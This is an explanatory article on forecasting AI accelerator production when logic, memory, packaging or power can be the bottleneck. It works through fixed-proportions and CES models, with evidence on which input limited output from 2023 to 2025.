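# Forecasting national AI compute production when any of several inputs can be the bottleneck

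## What goes into AI compute, and what counts as a country's production?

AI compute is the processing power that data centres devote to training and running AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, also called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, which do many simple calculations in parallel. Governments want to know how many of these chips a country can make or obtain in a year. The United States has put export controls on chips and chipmaking machines at the centre of its AI policy towards China, and whether those controls work depends largely on what China can produce without the restricted goods. Forecasts of national compute production estimate such quantities, usually a few years ahead.

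Production of AI accelerators is harder to forecast than the output of a single factory because separate industries make the processors and the memory. Another process joins the two, and the finished device must be installed in a server with power and cooling before it can be used. A surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest part limits total production.

### From wafer to running server

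Production starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry takes a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and uses light to print circuits onto it in layers. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" name successive generations of this process, each denser than the last. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, counts about 70 printed layers on a 3 nm wafer. About 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. (Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry.)

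Testing and cutting turn the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so the biggest accelerators join two or more. The research institute Epoch AI, in its *Methodology* for estimating the supply of chip components, puts the yield, or share of dies that pass testing, at 50 to 85% for advanced processes, with large dies failing more often. It also estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. China's leading foundry, SMIC, works without EUV machines. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

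A logic die can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so much of the logic in an accelerator with ordinary memory would sit idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking chips of DRAM, the working memory in laptops and phones, and connecting the stack to the logic die through a very wide set of wires. Patel calculates that a stack of the current generation, HBM4, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 mm of the die's edge, while ordinary DDR5 memory would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second across the same length. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. In China, CXMT and the smaller XMC have only begun to raise their output.

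The next step is advanced packaging, which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is the standard for high-end accelerators, and conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. A failed package usually ruins working dies and memory. Epoch assumes that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that memory and packaging capacity are used about eight weeks before the sale. Many of the chips sold in January and February therefore contain parts made the previous year.

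The accelerator then goes into a server. NVIDIA sells a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that holds 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 conventional processors and the network chips that link them. The rack needs a building, a cooling system and electricity from the grid or from on-site generators.

None of these inputs can stand in for another, and the factories do not convert quickly either: a logic fab and a DRAM fab use different mixes of tools and chemistry, so Patel rules out switching one to the other in a short time. What producers can do is substitute within an input, at a price:

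- For logic, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, as its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).
- For packaging, Intel offers a rival technique called EMIB. Wei welcomed it on the July call, where TSMC (2026) hoped it would take over some of the load.
- For memory, Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of DRAM. It has half the memory bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C, and Huawei aims it at the stage of answering a query in which the model reads the prompt, where bandwidth matters less.
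- For power, only three companies make large combined-cycle gas turbines, but Patel's firm tracks more than sixteen suppliers of gas-fired generating equipment, some of them selling ship engines.

The memory case matters most for forecasting because a forecaster who assumed that every Ascend chip needs HBM would have left out the 950PR. Epoch expects about 750,000 of those chips in 2026.

### What one gigawatt requires

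The industry often states its plans in gigawatts of data-centre capacity. According to Patel, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Memory accounts for nearly three quarters of these wafers, which is a good reason not to forecast from logic alone. Logic and memory also compete for ASML's EUV machines. Patel calculates that the three groups of wafers need roughly two million EUV exposures in total, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year occupies about three and a half machines full time.

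These requirements are for a whole data centre, so dividing them by the number of accelerators can overstate what each accelerator needs. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin accelerators into 100 megawatts, or 400,000 into a gigawatt. On that basis, each 3 nm wafer supports about seven accelerators and each DRAM wafer between two and three. Seven is low for a wafer that yields dozens of good dies, probably because the 55,000 wafers also have to supply the rack's conventional processors and network chips, most of which also use 3 nm. The DRAM figure has the same problem, since a Rubin rack can hold up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR beside its 20.7 terabytes of HBM4.

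The two figures may also define a gigawatt differently. Patel's gigawatt is the power the servers draw, to which he adds 20 to 30% for losses in transmission, conversion and cooling. Nvidia's figure is for a whole data centre built to Nvidia's design. The per-chip numbers are accurate to perhaps a factor of two, which is enough to show that memory is the larger demand but not precise enough to convert a wafer count into a number of accelerators.

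Requirements also change with every product generation. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while a B300, from the following Blackwell generation, has 288 GB. Using the H100's memory requirement to forecast B300 production would underestimate the HBM needed by a factor of 3.6.

### How long new capacity takes

Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A new process generation takes longer. By July, TSMC was quoting five to seven years from the start of development to volume production. Patel says a memory fab takes two years. Packaging lines are faster to build. In the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

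Data centres can be built faster than any fab. Patel says they take less than a year and cites one that Amazon built in eight months. Quartz (2026) reports a projection that xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, would take twelve months to reach a gigawatt. These are fast cases, though. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch's range for large AI sites, which is just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) puts the shell alone at 18 to 24 months in most American markets and the average wait for power at four years, which is longer than it takes to build a fab.

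So Patel's comparison holds for a well-funded company that already has a site and a source of electricity, but not for every project in a country. For a forecaster, the important difference is that data centre lead times vary more than fab lead times. Logic capacity two years out is mostly known already, since TSMC has scheduled volume production at its next 3 nm fabs for the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. Converted tools and better productivity can add to that capacity, but another new fab cannot be finished in time. A data centre that nobody has announced yet could be running within the same two years, or could still be waiting for a grid connection when they end.

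### Three meanings of national production

Forecasts use "national compute" for at least three quantities: the accelerators made in a country, those made anywhere for its companies, and those installed in its data centres. For example, NVIDIA is supplying 27,500 Rubin accelerators to a project in Japan. They count towards the United States by company, Japan by installation, and mostly Taiwan by place of manufacture, at least until the Arizona fab opens. Their memory may well be Korean.

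Estimates of China's production vary widely depending on what counts as Chinese. The common unit here is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Many of them depend on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpile of such parts during the year. The table shows Huawei's output under increasingly strict definitions of "Chinese".

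| Which accelerators count | Number, 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All those made for Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Those whose memory Chinese firms could supply | 990,000 | about 500,000 |
| Those with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |

The accelerator counts come from Epoch. The last two H100e figures follow from Epoch's rating of the Ascend 950, which has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Huawei's output for the same year varies by a factor of seven across the rows. Even the top row is lower than China's total, because Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others also design accelerators and compete with Huawei for the same memory.

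Installed compute also differs from production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. None of it would count as Chinese production. The estimate also covers a stock built up over several years, so it isn't directly comparable to production, which is a yearly flow.

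Chips can also sit uninstalled after they are made. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses in its model, Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers it did not yet have permission to supply. Making these chips had used logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity, but they were adding nothing to any country's working compute.

Data on who owns AI compute are often used as a proxy for where it is installed, but they are only a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, but these companies run data centres in many countries. A country can also have a chip fab without producing finished accelerators. TSMC's first Arizona fab began commercial production in late 2024, but Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that the company was still applying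 for a permit to build an advanced assembly plant there.

A forecast has to define production first because the limiting input depends on the definition. The supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators China can make from its own parts. Stockpiles and smuggled memory raise the number that Huawei can ship, and installed compute also depends on imports and electricity.

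### Chips, dies and H100-equivalents

"Chip" can mean a single die or the whole packaged device, and for many current products the two counts differ by a factor of two. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two logic dies. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 430,000 units of the 910C in 2026, which would take 860,000 working dies, plus more to make up for packages that fail. A forecaster who counts each die a foundry makes as a chip will report double the true number of accelerators. Below, "accelerator" and "chip" both mean the packaged device.

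In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would start counting dies instead of packages, so a Rubin rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. SemiAnalysis complained about the change at the time. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to NVL72 for the same 72 packages, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference page on Rubin. Documents from the months in between can make Rubin racks look twice as large as they are.

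H100-equivalents (H100e) make it possible to add up chips of unequal power. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei at 1.5 million accelerators and Nvidia at 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or one to 26. The second ratio is the better guide to how much computing power each company ships, though it is based on rated speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. The gap also depends on which measure of performance is used. If only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's in arithmetic speed and 1.4% in memory bandwidth.

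A forecaster cannot work out from an H100e figure how much of each input a country needs. Nvidia's 2026 products have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so the same supply of HBM yields much more compute in Nvidia's chips. The calculation therefore has to convert wafers to working dies, then dies to packaged accelerators, and then accelerators to H100e.

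## What does it mean for one input to limit output?

A forecaster can convert the supply of each input, such as logic dies or memory, into the number of accelerators it would allow. These numbers are rarely equal. Every accelerator needs all of the inputs, so the smallest number is the most the country can make.

Economists call this a fixed-proportions or Leontief model, after Wassily Leontief. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) credits Leontief's 1936 work with launching input-output economics, the study of how industries supply one another.

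### The minimum formula

For a given year,

N = the smallest, over all inputs i, of (Sᵢ + Kᵢ − Uᵢ) × yᵢ ÷ aᵢ

where

- N is the number of accelerators;
- Sᵢ is the new supply of input i during the year;
- Kᵢ is the stockpile of input i from earlier years;
- Uᵢ is the amount that goes to other uses, such as phones and PCs;
- yᵢ is the yield, the share of the input that ends up in working accelerators;
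- aᵢ is the input requirement, the amount of input i in one accelerator.

The result for each input is its ceiling. The input with the lowest ceiling is the binding input, and the others have slack.

Power limits how many accelerators a country can run, but factories can make more than data centres can power, so a forecast of manufactured accelerators leaves power out. In a forecast of installed accelerators, Sᵢ is all the power that data centres can draw, and Uᵢ includes the power that older accelerators already use.

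### An invented country

Suppose a country's accelerators each have two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and draw 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. After supplying phones, PCs and older data centres, the country has the following supplies left for accelerators.

| Input | Supply | Conversion | Ceiling | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60,000 wafers | × 40 good dies ÷ 2 | 1.2 million | 25,000 wafers |
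| Memory | 5.6 million stacks | ÷ 8 | 0.7 million | none |
| Packaging | 90,000 wafers | × 10 packages | 0.9 million | 20,000 wafers |
| Power | 1.5 GW | ÷ 1.5 kW | 1.0 million | 0.45 GW |

Memory limits output, so the country makes and runs 0.7 million accelerators. A forecast based only on the supply of logic chips would have predicted 1.2 million, 71% too high.

The error grows with the logic supply. With 50% more logic wafers, the logic ceiling rises to 1.8 million, but output stays at 0.7 million. A forecaster who tracked only the foundry would report an increase in compute production when there had been none.

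With 50% more memory, the country has 8.4 million stacks, enough for 1.05 million accelerators. The extra memory could support 0.35 million more accelerators, but output rises by only 0.2 million because packaging becomes the binding input at 0.9 million, leaving 1.2 million stacks unused. To use all of its original logic supply, the country would need 4 million more stacks, 30,000 more packaging wafers and another 0.3 gigawatts, all in the same year.

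A redesign can increase the number of accelerators as much as new supply can. If each accelerator used six stacks instead of eight, the same 5.6 million stacks would be enough for 0.93 million accelerators, and output would again stop at 0.9 million. The country's total arithmetic speed would rise by 29%, but the number of stacks in use would fall slightly, from 5.6 million to 5.4 million. The redesign would therefore add no capacity for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

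A stockpile also raises output, but only once. If the country had 1.6 million stacks left over from earlier years, it could make 0.9 million accelerators this year. Next year output would fall back to 0.7 million, even if no factory had changed. A forecaster who extended the trend from the good year would overestimate next year's output by more than a quarter.

### What one more unit is worth

The marginal value of an input, also called its shadow price, is the extra output from one more unit of it when the supply of every other input stays the same. In the invented country, one more HBM stack adds an eighth of an accelerator, so a million more stacks add 125,000 accelerators. One more logic wafer adds nothing, because the country already has 25,000 wafers that it cannot use. Packaging and power are also slack, and any slack input has a shadow price of zero.

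Shadow prices hold only over a limited range. After 1.6 million extra stacks, the shadow price of memory drops to zero and the shadow price of a packaging wafer rises from zero to ten accelerators. At exactly 7.2 million stacks, memory and packaging limit output to the same level. Adding only one input then doesn't raise output, but losing some of either reduces it. To produce more, a country in that position has to expand both together.

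In a competitive market, actual prices should move towards these values. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that in an efficient economy the price of each good equals its shadow price, measured in money. It also shows that, as goods approach fixed proportions and no producer can shift resources, a good's price relative to the others goes to infinity when it becomes slightly scarce and to zero when it becomes slightly abundant.

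Real prices do not go that far, because the surplus has other uses. A phone maker, for example, will buy spare logic wafers at some price. But the scarce input can still be expensive. Suppose an accelerator sells for $20,000, and its maker already has the dies, has no other use for them, and has no other costs. The maker would pay up to $2,500 for each of the eight memory stacks it lacks, whatever they cost to produce.

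### Yield, and why late failures cost more

The table does not account for packaging failures. A failed package usually destroys the dies and memory inside it, so packaging yield affects the ceilings for logic and memory as well as for packaging.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard model of this kind of production. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, a rubber seal called an O-ring, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and task j preserves an average share qⱼ of the product's value. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Small differences in quality therefore compound across tasks, and more low-quality work on a task cannot substitute for doing it well.

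An accelerator package fits this model closely. Suppose each of the ten attachments, two dies and eight stacks, succeeds 99% of the time. All ten then succeed in 90% of packages, and the invented country's output falls from 0.7 million to about 0.63 million accelerators. If each attachment succeeds 98% of the time, 82% of packages work and output is about 0.57 million, some 60,000 fewer than at 99%.

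Memory is the binding input in this country, so more packaging capacity would not raise output, but better packaging yield would, because fewer memory stacks would be wasted. The yield yᵢ in the formula therefore has to cover every step from the input to the finished accelerator. For memory, it includes both the share of stacks that pass their own tests and the share that survive packaging.

Kremer also considers production in stages, where mistakes at a late stage destroy more valuable inputs than mistakes at an early one. When the foundry finds a bad die in testing, it loses one die, but a bad package wastes two good dies and eight good stacks.

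Logic yield matters much less in this example than the chip industry's attention to it suggests. A logic wafer with room for 60 dies that produces 40 good ones has a yield of 67%. If packaging never failed, that yield could fall to 39% before logic became the binding input. Kremer's rule that quantity cannot replace quality applies within one production chain, but a foundry with spare capacity can make up for low yield by starting more wafers.

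### When inputs can partly replace each other

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Economists use a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = (w₁z₁^η + w₂z₂^η + … + wₙzₙ^η)^(1/η)

Here Y is output, zᵢ is the ceiling for input i, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. When the inputs are in balance, a weight is roughly the input's share of total cost. The number η determines how easily one input can replace another. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − η), which describes how much producers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If memory doubles in price relative to logic and σ is 0.5, producers cut the ratio of memory to logic by 29%. If σ is 0.05, they cut it by 3%.

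Jones uses a version with equal weights and points out that the formula is then a family of averages. It is the ordinary mean when η = 1, the geometric mean when η = 0, and the harmonic mean when η = −1. As η goes to minus infinity, σ goes to zero and the formula becomes the minimum, because a large negative power makes the smallest number dominate the sum. For example, when η = −9, the memory ceiling of 0.7 contributes 25 to the sum and the logic ceiling of 1.2 contributes 0.2.

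Applied to the invented country, with equal weights for the four inputs, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, millions of accelerators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 0 (the minimum) | 0.70 |

The minimum formula is a good approximation only if the elasticity is very low. At an elasticity of 0.5, it underestimates output by almost a quarter. For a chip already in production, an elasticity near zero is realistic, because a package designed for eight stacks needs eight at any price. Over a longer period, companies can change the design, move capacity or build more.

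### Redesign, reallocation and new capacity

Redesigning a chip lowers the input requirement, aᵢ. A company can use fewer memory stacks or a different kind of memory, as Huawei did with the Ascend 950PR. A variant that keeps the same logic die might take less than a year, but a new die usually takes two years or more to design, test and bring to volume production. A redesign that starts after a shortage appears will often come too late to increase the following year's output.

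Reallocation lowers Uᵢ, the amount that phones, PCs and other products use. It can be the fastest of the three because the factories already exist, but a decision to favour AI chips still takes about half a year to affect sales. An advanced wafer spends three months or more in the fab, and Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks before the accelerator is sold. The amount that can be reallocated is also limited. A country can take logic wafers away from phones only if it makes phone chips on a suitable process, and a line that makes ordinary DRAM needs extra equipment before it can produce HBM.

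Baqaee and Farhi show that a shortage limits output less when labour can move to the scarce good. In their simplest model, consumers need several goods in fixed proportions. If no labour can move between goods, the elasticity for the economy as a whole is zero. If all of it can, the elasticity is 0.5, even though nobody can substitute one good for another. In the invented country, free movement between four industries of equal size would raise output from 0.7 million to 0.91 million.

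Chipmaking is much closer to the first case. By Baqaee and Farhi's formula, if movable labour makes up only a tenth of each producer's costs, the elasticity is 0.09, and the invented country makes about 0.80 million accelerators. Logic fabs cannot switch to memory quickly, so most of the movement has to happen within each industry. For example, TSMC's conversion of 5 nm tools raises the supply of advanced logic but not of memory.

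Building new capacity raises Sᵢ and usually takes the longest, from about a year for packaging lines up to three to five years for a logic fab to reach full output.

The elasticity for accelerators therefore depends on the time horizon. It is close to zero over a few months and rises as redesign and reallocation take effect. After several years it hardly matters, because companies have had time to build more of whatever was scarce.

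### Do high prices dissolve every bottleneck?

Many economists would object that a shortage raises the price of the scarce input, and that a high enough price leads people to find more of it or do without. On this view, a forecast based on the minimum will be too pessimistic because it leaves out these responses.

The best recent evidence for the objection comes from Germany, which got about 55% of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 a group of economists predicted that losing this gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3% in the first year. Studies for trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%. Russia cut deliveries in June and stopped the main pipeline completely at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries and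 reduced its gas consumption by about 20%. Its economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

Moll and colleagues explain the result with a CES calculation. If the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs is zero, a 20% cut in gas lowers production by 20%. If the elasticity is 0.05, production falls by only 2.7%. This looks like a serious problem for the minimum formula, because nobody can measure the elasticity for AI chips precisely enough to tell 0.05 from zero.

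But the calculation depends on gas being a small part of the economy. The CES formula above reproduces the 2.7% if gas has a weight of about 1%. A little substitution helps much less when the input has a larger weight or the shortage is larger. Memory is a much larger part of an accelerator, and with a weight of 25% and the same elasticity, a 20% shortage would lower output by 14%. Even with a weight of 1%, a 50% shortage would lower output by 36%.

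The German figures also measure the output of a whole economy, while a compute forecast covers a single product that uses the scarce input heavily. German chemicals and glass are a fairer comparison. Production in such energy-intensive industries fell by up to 20%, while industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Germany could import chemicals and keep producing other goods. A country can also import accelerators to increase its installed compute, but imports don't increase the number it can make itself.

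Evidence from a sudden shortage of specialised parts is closer to the chip industry. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Japanese factories could not supply their American affiliates for several months. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) compares the affiliates' imports of parts with their outgoing shipments during this period. The affiliates' output, measured by shipments, fell at once and by about as much as their imports, as the minimum formula would predict. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between different materials, and 0.03 between materials as a group and the firm's own labour and capital. Other American firms that bought Japanese parts could substitute more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62 between materials.

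The affiliates mostly bought from their own parent companies, and probably used parts that no other supplier matched exactly. HBM is similar because each accelerator is designed around a particular generation of it. But the shortage lasted only until about July, and Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity depends on the time horizon. Their estimates support using the minimum for a shortage of a few months, but are weaker evidence about a shortage of two years.

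Estimates for whole industries are higher. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2026) estimates elasticities for 174 sectors of the American economy. The average is 0.49, and 86% of the sectors are below one. These sectors are much broader than a single product such as an accelerator, so 0.5 is probably too high for a chip whose design is already fixed. It may be reasonable over a period long enough to include a redesign.

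The forecast also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines each input. Baqaee and Farhi note that different industries tend to complement each other, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If one HBM maker falls short, another can take over some of its orders, but surplus logic dies can't make up for a shortage across all HBM makers. The formula should therefore treat HBM as one input, unless a company's accelerators can use only one supplier's stacks.

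An input's share of spending in a normal year is a poor guide to how much a shortage would hurt. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, but losing a large part of the electricity supply would do far more damage. The share also changes as the shortage gets worse. According to *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025), oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. A further disruption of the same size would have done four times as much harm in 1980 as in 1972. A forecaster who takes memory's weight from a year when memory was plentiful will underestimate the effect of a shortage.

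High prices therefore weaken bottlenecks, but only as fast as producers can redesign products, reallocate inputs and add capacity. Most of the designs and factories that will determine output in the next twelve months are already settled, so the minimum of today's ceilings is a good approximation. For output three years from now, a forecaster should first estimate how far each ceiling will have moved in response to the shortage, then take the minimum of the new ceilings. Applying today's ceilings to a distant year would repeat the mistake that the pessimists made about German gas.

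Such predictions also assume that governments leave price signals and incentives in place, as Hassan (2023) points out about the German study in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*. Germany could outbid other buyers for gas on the world market, but a country under export controls may be unable to buy HBM legally at any price. A higher price then mostly rewards smugglers and domestic producers, and the domestic producers still need time to build capacity. If HBM is short worldwide, higher prices determine which countries get the accelerators long before they increase the total number.

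## Which input has limited chip output since 2023, and how can one tell?

Real suppliers publish far less than the invented country did. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately. Analysts therefore infer which input is limiting output from indirect signs such as prices, idle factories and unfinished stock. These signs suggest that the limit was packaging in 2023 and again around the start of 2025, then HBM in the second half of 2025. In 2026 both 3 nm logic and memory are in short supply, and analysts disagree about which limits output more.

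### Signs of a binding input

| Sign | Why a binding input produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips use most of the supply | Few other users remain to outbid | A product with no other use has a high AI share even in a glut |
| High prices and supplier margins | Buyers will pay up to the shadow price | Contracts and pricing policies hold prices down, and a company's margin mixes many products |
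| Idle capacity in other inputs | Producers cannot use all they have | Suppliers avoid building capacity that would stand idle |
| Long lead times | Orders queue for the scarce input | Buyers over-order, and a queue for finished accelerators does not show which part is missing |
| Piles of unmatched components | Parts wait for the missing one | Buyers also hoard the scarce part |
| Buyers pay for a supplier's expansion | They cannot get enough from existing factories | New factories take years, so the money reflects expected shortages |
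| Redesigns that use less of an input | Designers economise on what is scarce | Redesigns are slow, and customers may want more of the input anyway |

AI's share of an input's supply shows how far accelerator makers could expand by outbidding other users. If AI chips use a share s of the input, buying the rest would multiply AI's supply by 1/s. At a share of 12%, AI could get more than eight times as much. At 90%, it could get only 11% more, and any further growth would need new capacity.

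Order books are a poor guide to the size of a shortage. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's C.C. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage.

A more direct test of whether an input is binding is to add supply and see whether output rises. Nobody can run this experiment deliberately, but a supplier's expansion sometimes approximates it. If packaging capacity grows and accelerator makers leave part of it unused, packaging is no longer the limit.

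### 2023: packaging

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) reported that utilization of TSMC's 5 nm lines had fallen below 70%. Demand for PCs, phones and ordinary servers was weak. Nvidia made the H100 on a version of the same process and had no trouble getting wafers, yet the H100 was sold out until the first quarter of 2024.

Nvidia ordered dies well before anyone could package them. TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers in a die bank until the rest of the supply chain caught up. These early orders are stronger evidence against a logic shortage than the idle lines alone, though Nvidia placed them partly because TSMC gave it a somewhat better price for filling empty lines.

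That leaves packaging and HBM as possible bottlenecks. Both already went mostly to AI, and Patel and colleagues say that AI had used up the spare capacity in both by the first quarter of 2023. They called CoWoS "the real bottleneck" and described HBM as limited but growing, even though SK Hynix had more than 95% of the market for HBM3, the type in most H100s. Wei had recently mentioned a customer calling to ask for a big increase in packaging. The evidence that packaging limited output more than memory did comes mostly from one research firm's industry contacts, so this conclusion is less certain than the finding that logic was plentiful.

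Suppliers' profit margins in 2023 would have wrongly suggested that HBM was plentiful. *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026) describes that year as the bottom of the memory industry's worst slump. Samsung halved production, and SK Hynix and Micron had negative gross margins, meaning they sold chips for less than the chips cost to make. HBM was scarce, but company-wide results mostly reflected ordinary DRAM, which was plentiful. Even in the third quarter of 2024, HBM made up only about 30% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue.

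TSMC responded by expanding packaging. In June 2023 it opened a plant with enough cleanroom space for perhaps a million wafers a year across all its advanced packaging techniques, but it had not yet installed most of the tools. Epoch AI collected the CoWoS capacity estimates below from industry reports and took the HBM figures from Micron.

| Year | CoWoS capacity at year-end, wafers a month | HBM market during the year |
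|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | no estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | $18 billion |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | $35 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | no estimate |

At the midpoints, packaging capacity grew about 2.6 times in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025. The estimate for the end of 2026 implies growth of about 40%.

### How Epoch AI measured component use

The most detailed public evidence for 2024 and 2025 comes from two related analyses. In the first, Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

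The calculation runs the minimum formula in reverse. It starts with the number of accelerators and works out how much of each input they must have used:

1. Estimate how many accelerators of each type the four companies produced. Companies report revenue by division, so this means dividing revenue by an assumed price and product mix. For Nvidia and AMD, add chips and parts that went into inventory.
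2. Multiply by the input requirement and allow for yield.
3. Estimate the world supply. For logic, divide TSMC's revenue from each process by a price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm, then scale up for other foundries. For packaging, draw a straight line between the year-end estimates in the table above. For HBM, use the value of the whole market.
4. Shift the supply back in time to match when the parts were made.
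5. Divide the quantity used by the supply, and repeat the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers.

Epoch AI's later AI Chip Components explorer gives somewhat different shares for 2025, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic, though the article introducing it gives about 11% for logic. Much of the difference comes from how each analysis counts supply. The first assumed that logic dies are made 16 weeks before sale, so it compared 2025's accelerators with about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, many of them from late 2024. The explorer assumes ten weeks, and its quarterly supply estimates for 2025 add up to 3.8 million wafers. Twelve percent of the smaller supply and ten percent of the larger one are both roughly 400,000 wafers. When supply is growing quickly, the choice of months can change a share by a few points even if the number of chips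 stays the same.

The HBM figure has a more serious weakness because it measures supply by the value of what memory makers sold, while the packaging figure measures supply by capacity, used or not. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. A 90% share of sales shows that the four companies outbought everyone else and could gain little more by taking other buyers' supply. It does not show that they wanted more than they got, so showing a memory shortage requires other evidence.

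### From packaging to memory, 2024 to 2025

The quarterly figures show packaging easing as memory tightened.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Their share of HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was fully used in the winter of 2024–25. In the second quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 83% as TSMC's new lines came into use. The designers were still short of accelerators, so something other than packaging capacity was limiting production. This is the closest available evidence to the direct test.

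These percentages give only approximate timing. TSMC probably did not expand in a straight line, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is fragile, since small changes in assumptions push estimated use above capacity. The unattributed 16% at the end of 2025 may include use by chip designers that the model does not cover, so it does not measure idle capacity. Supply also differed by type of packaging. Stocks of chips packaged with the older CoWoS-S technique built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, stayed tight. Wei had said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, but some sold-out capacity can still go unused, or the spare capacity can be of the wrong type.

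The rise in AI's share of HBM, from 64% in late 2024 to 85% in early 2025, partly reflects the removal of Chinese buyers. The 64% covers only American designers, and Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in that month alone. Those stacks were worth perhaps $1.3 to 1.7 billion, around a fifth of the whole quarter's HBM market. AI's true share in late 2024 was therefore already well above 80%, and memory may have been nearly as tight as packaging.

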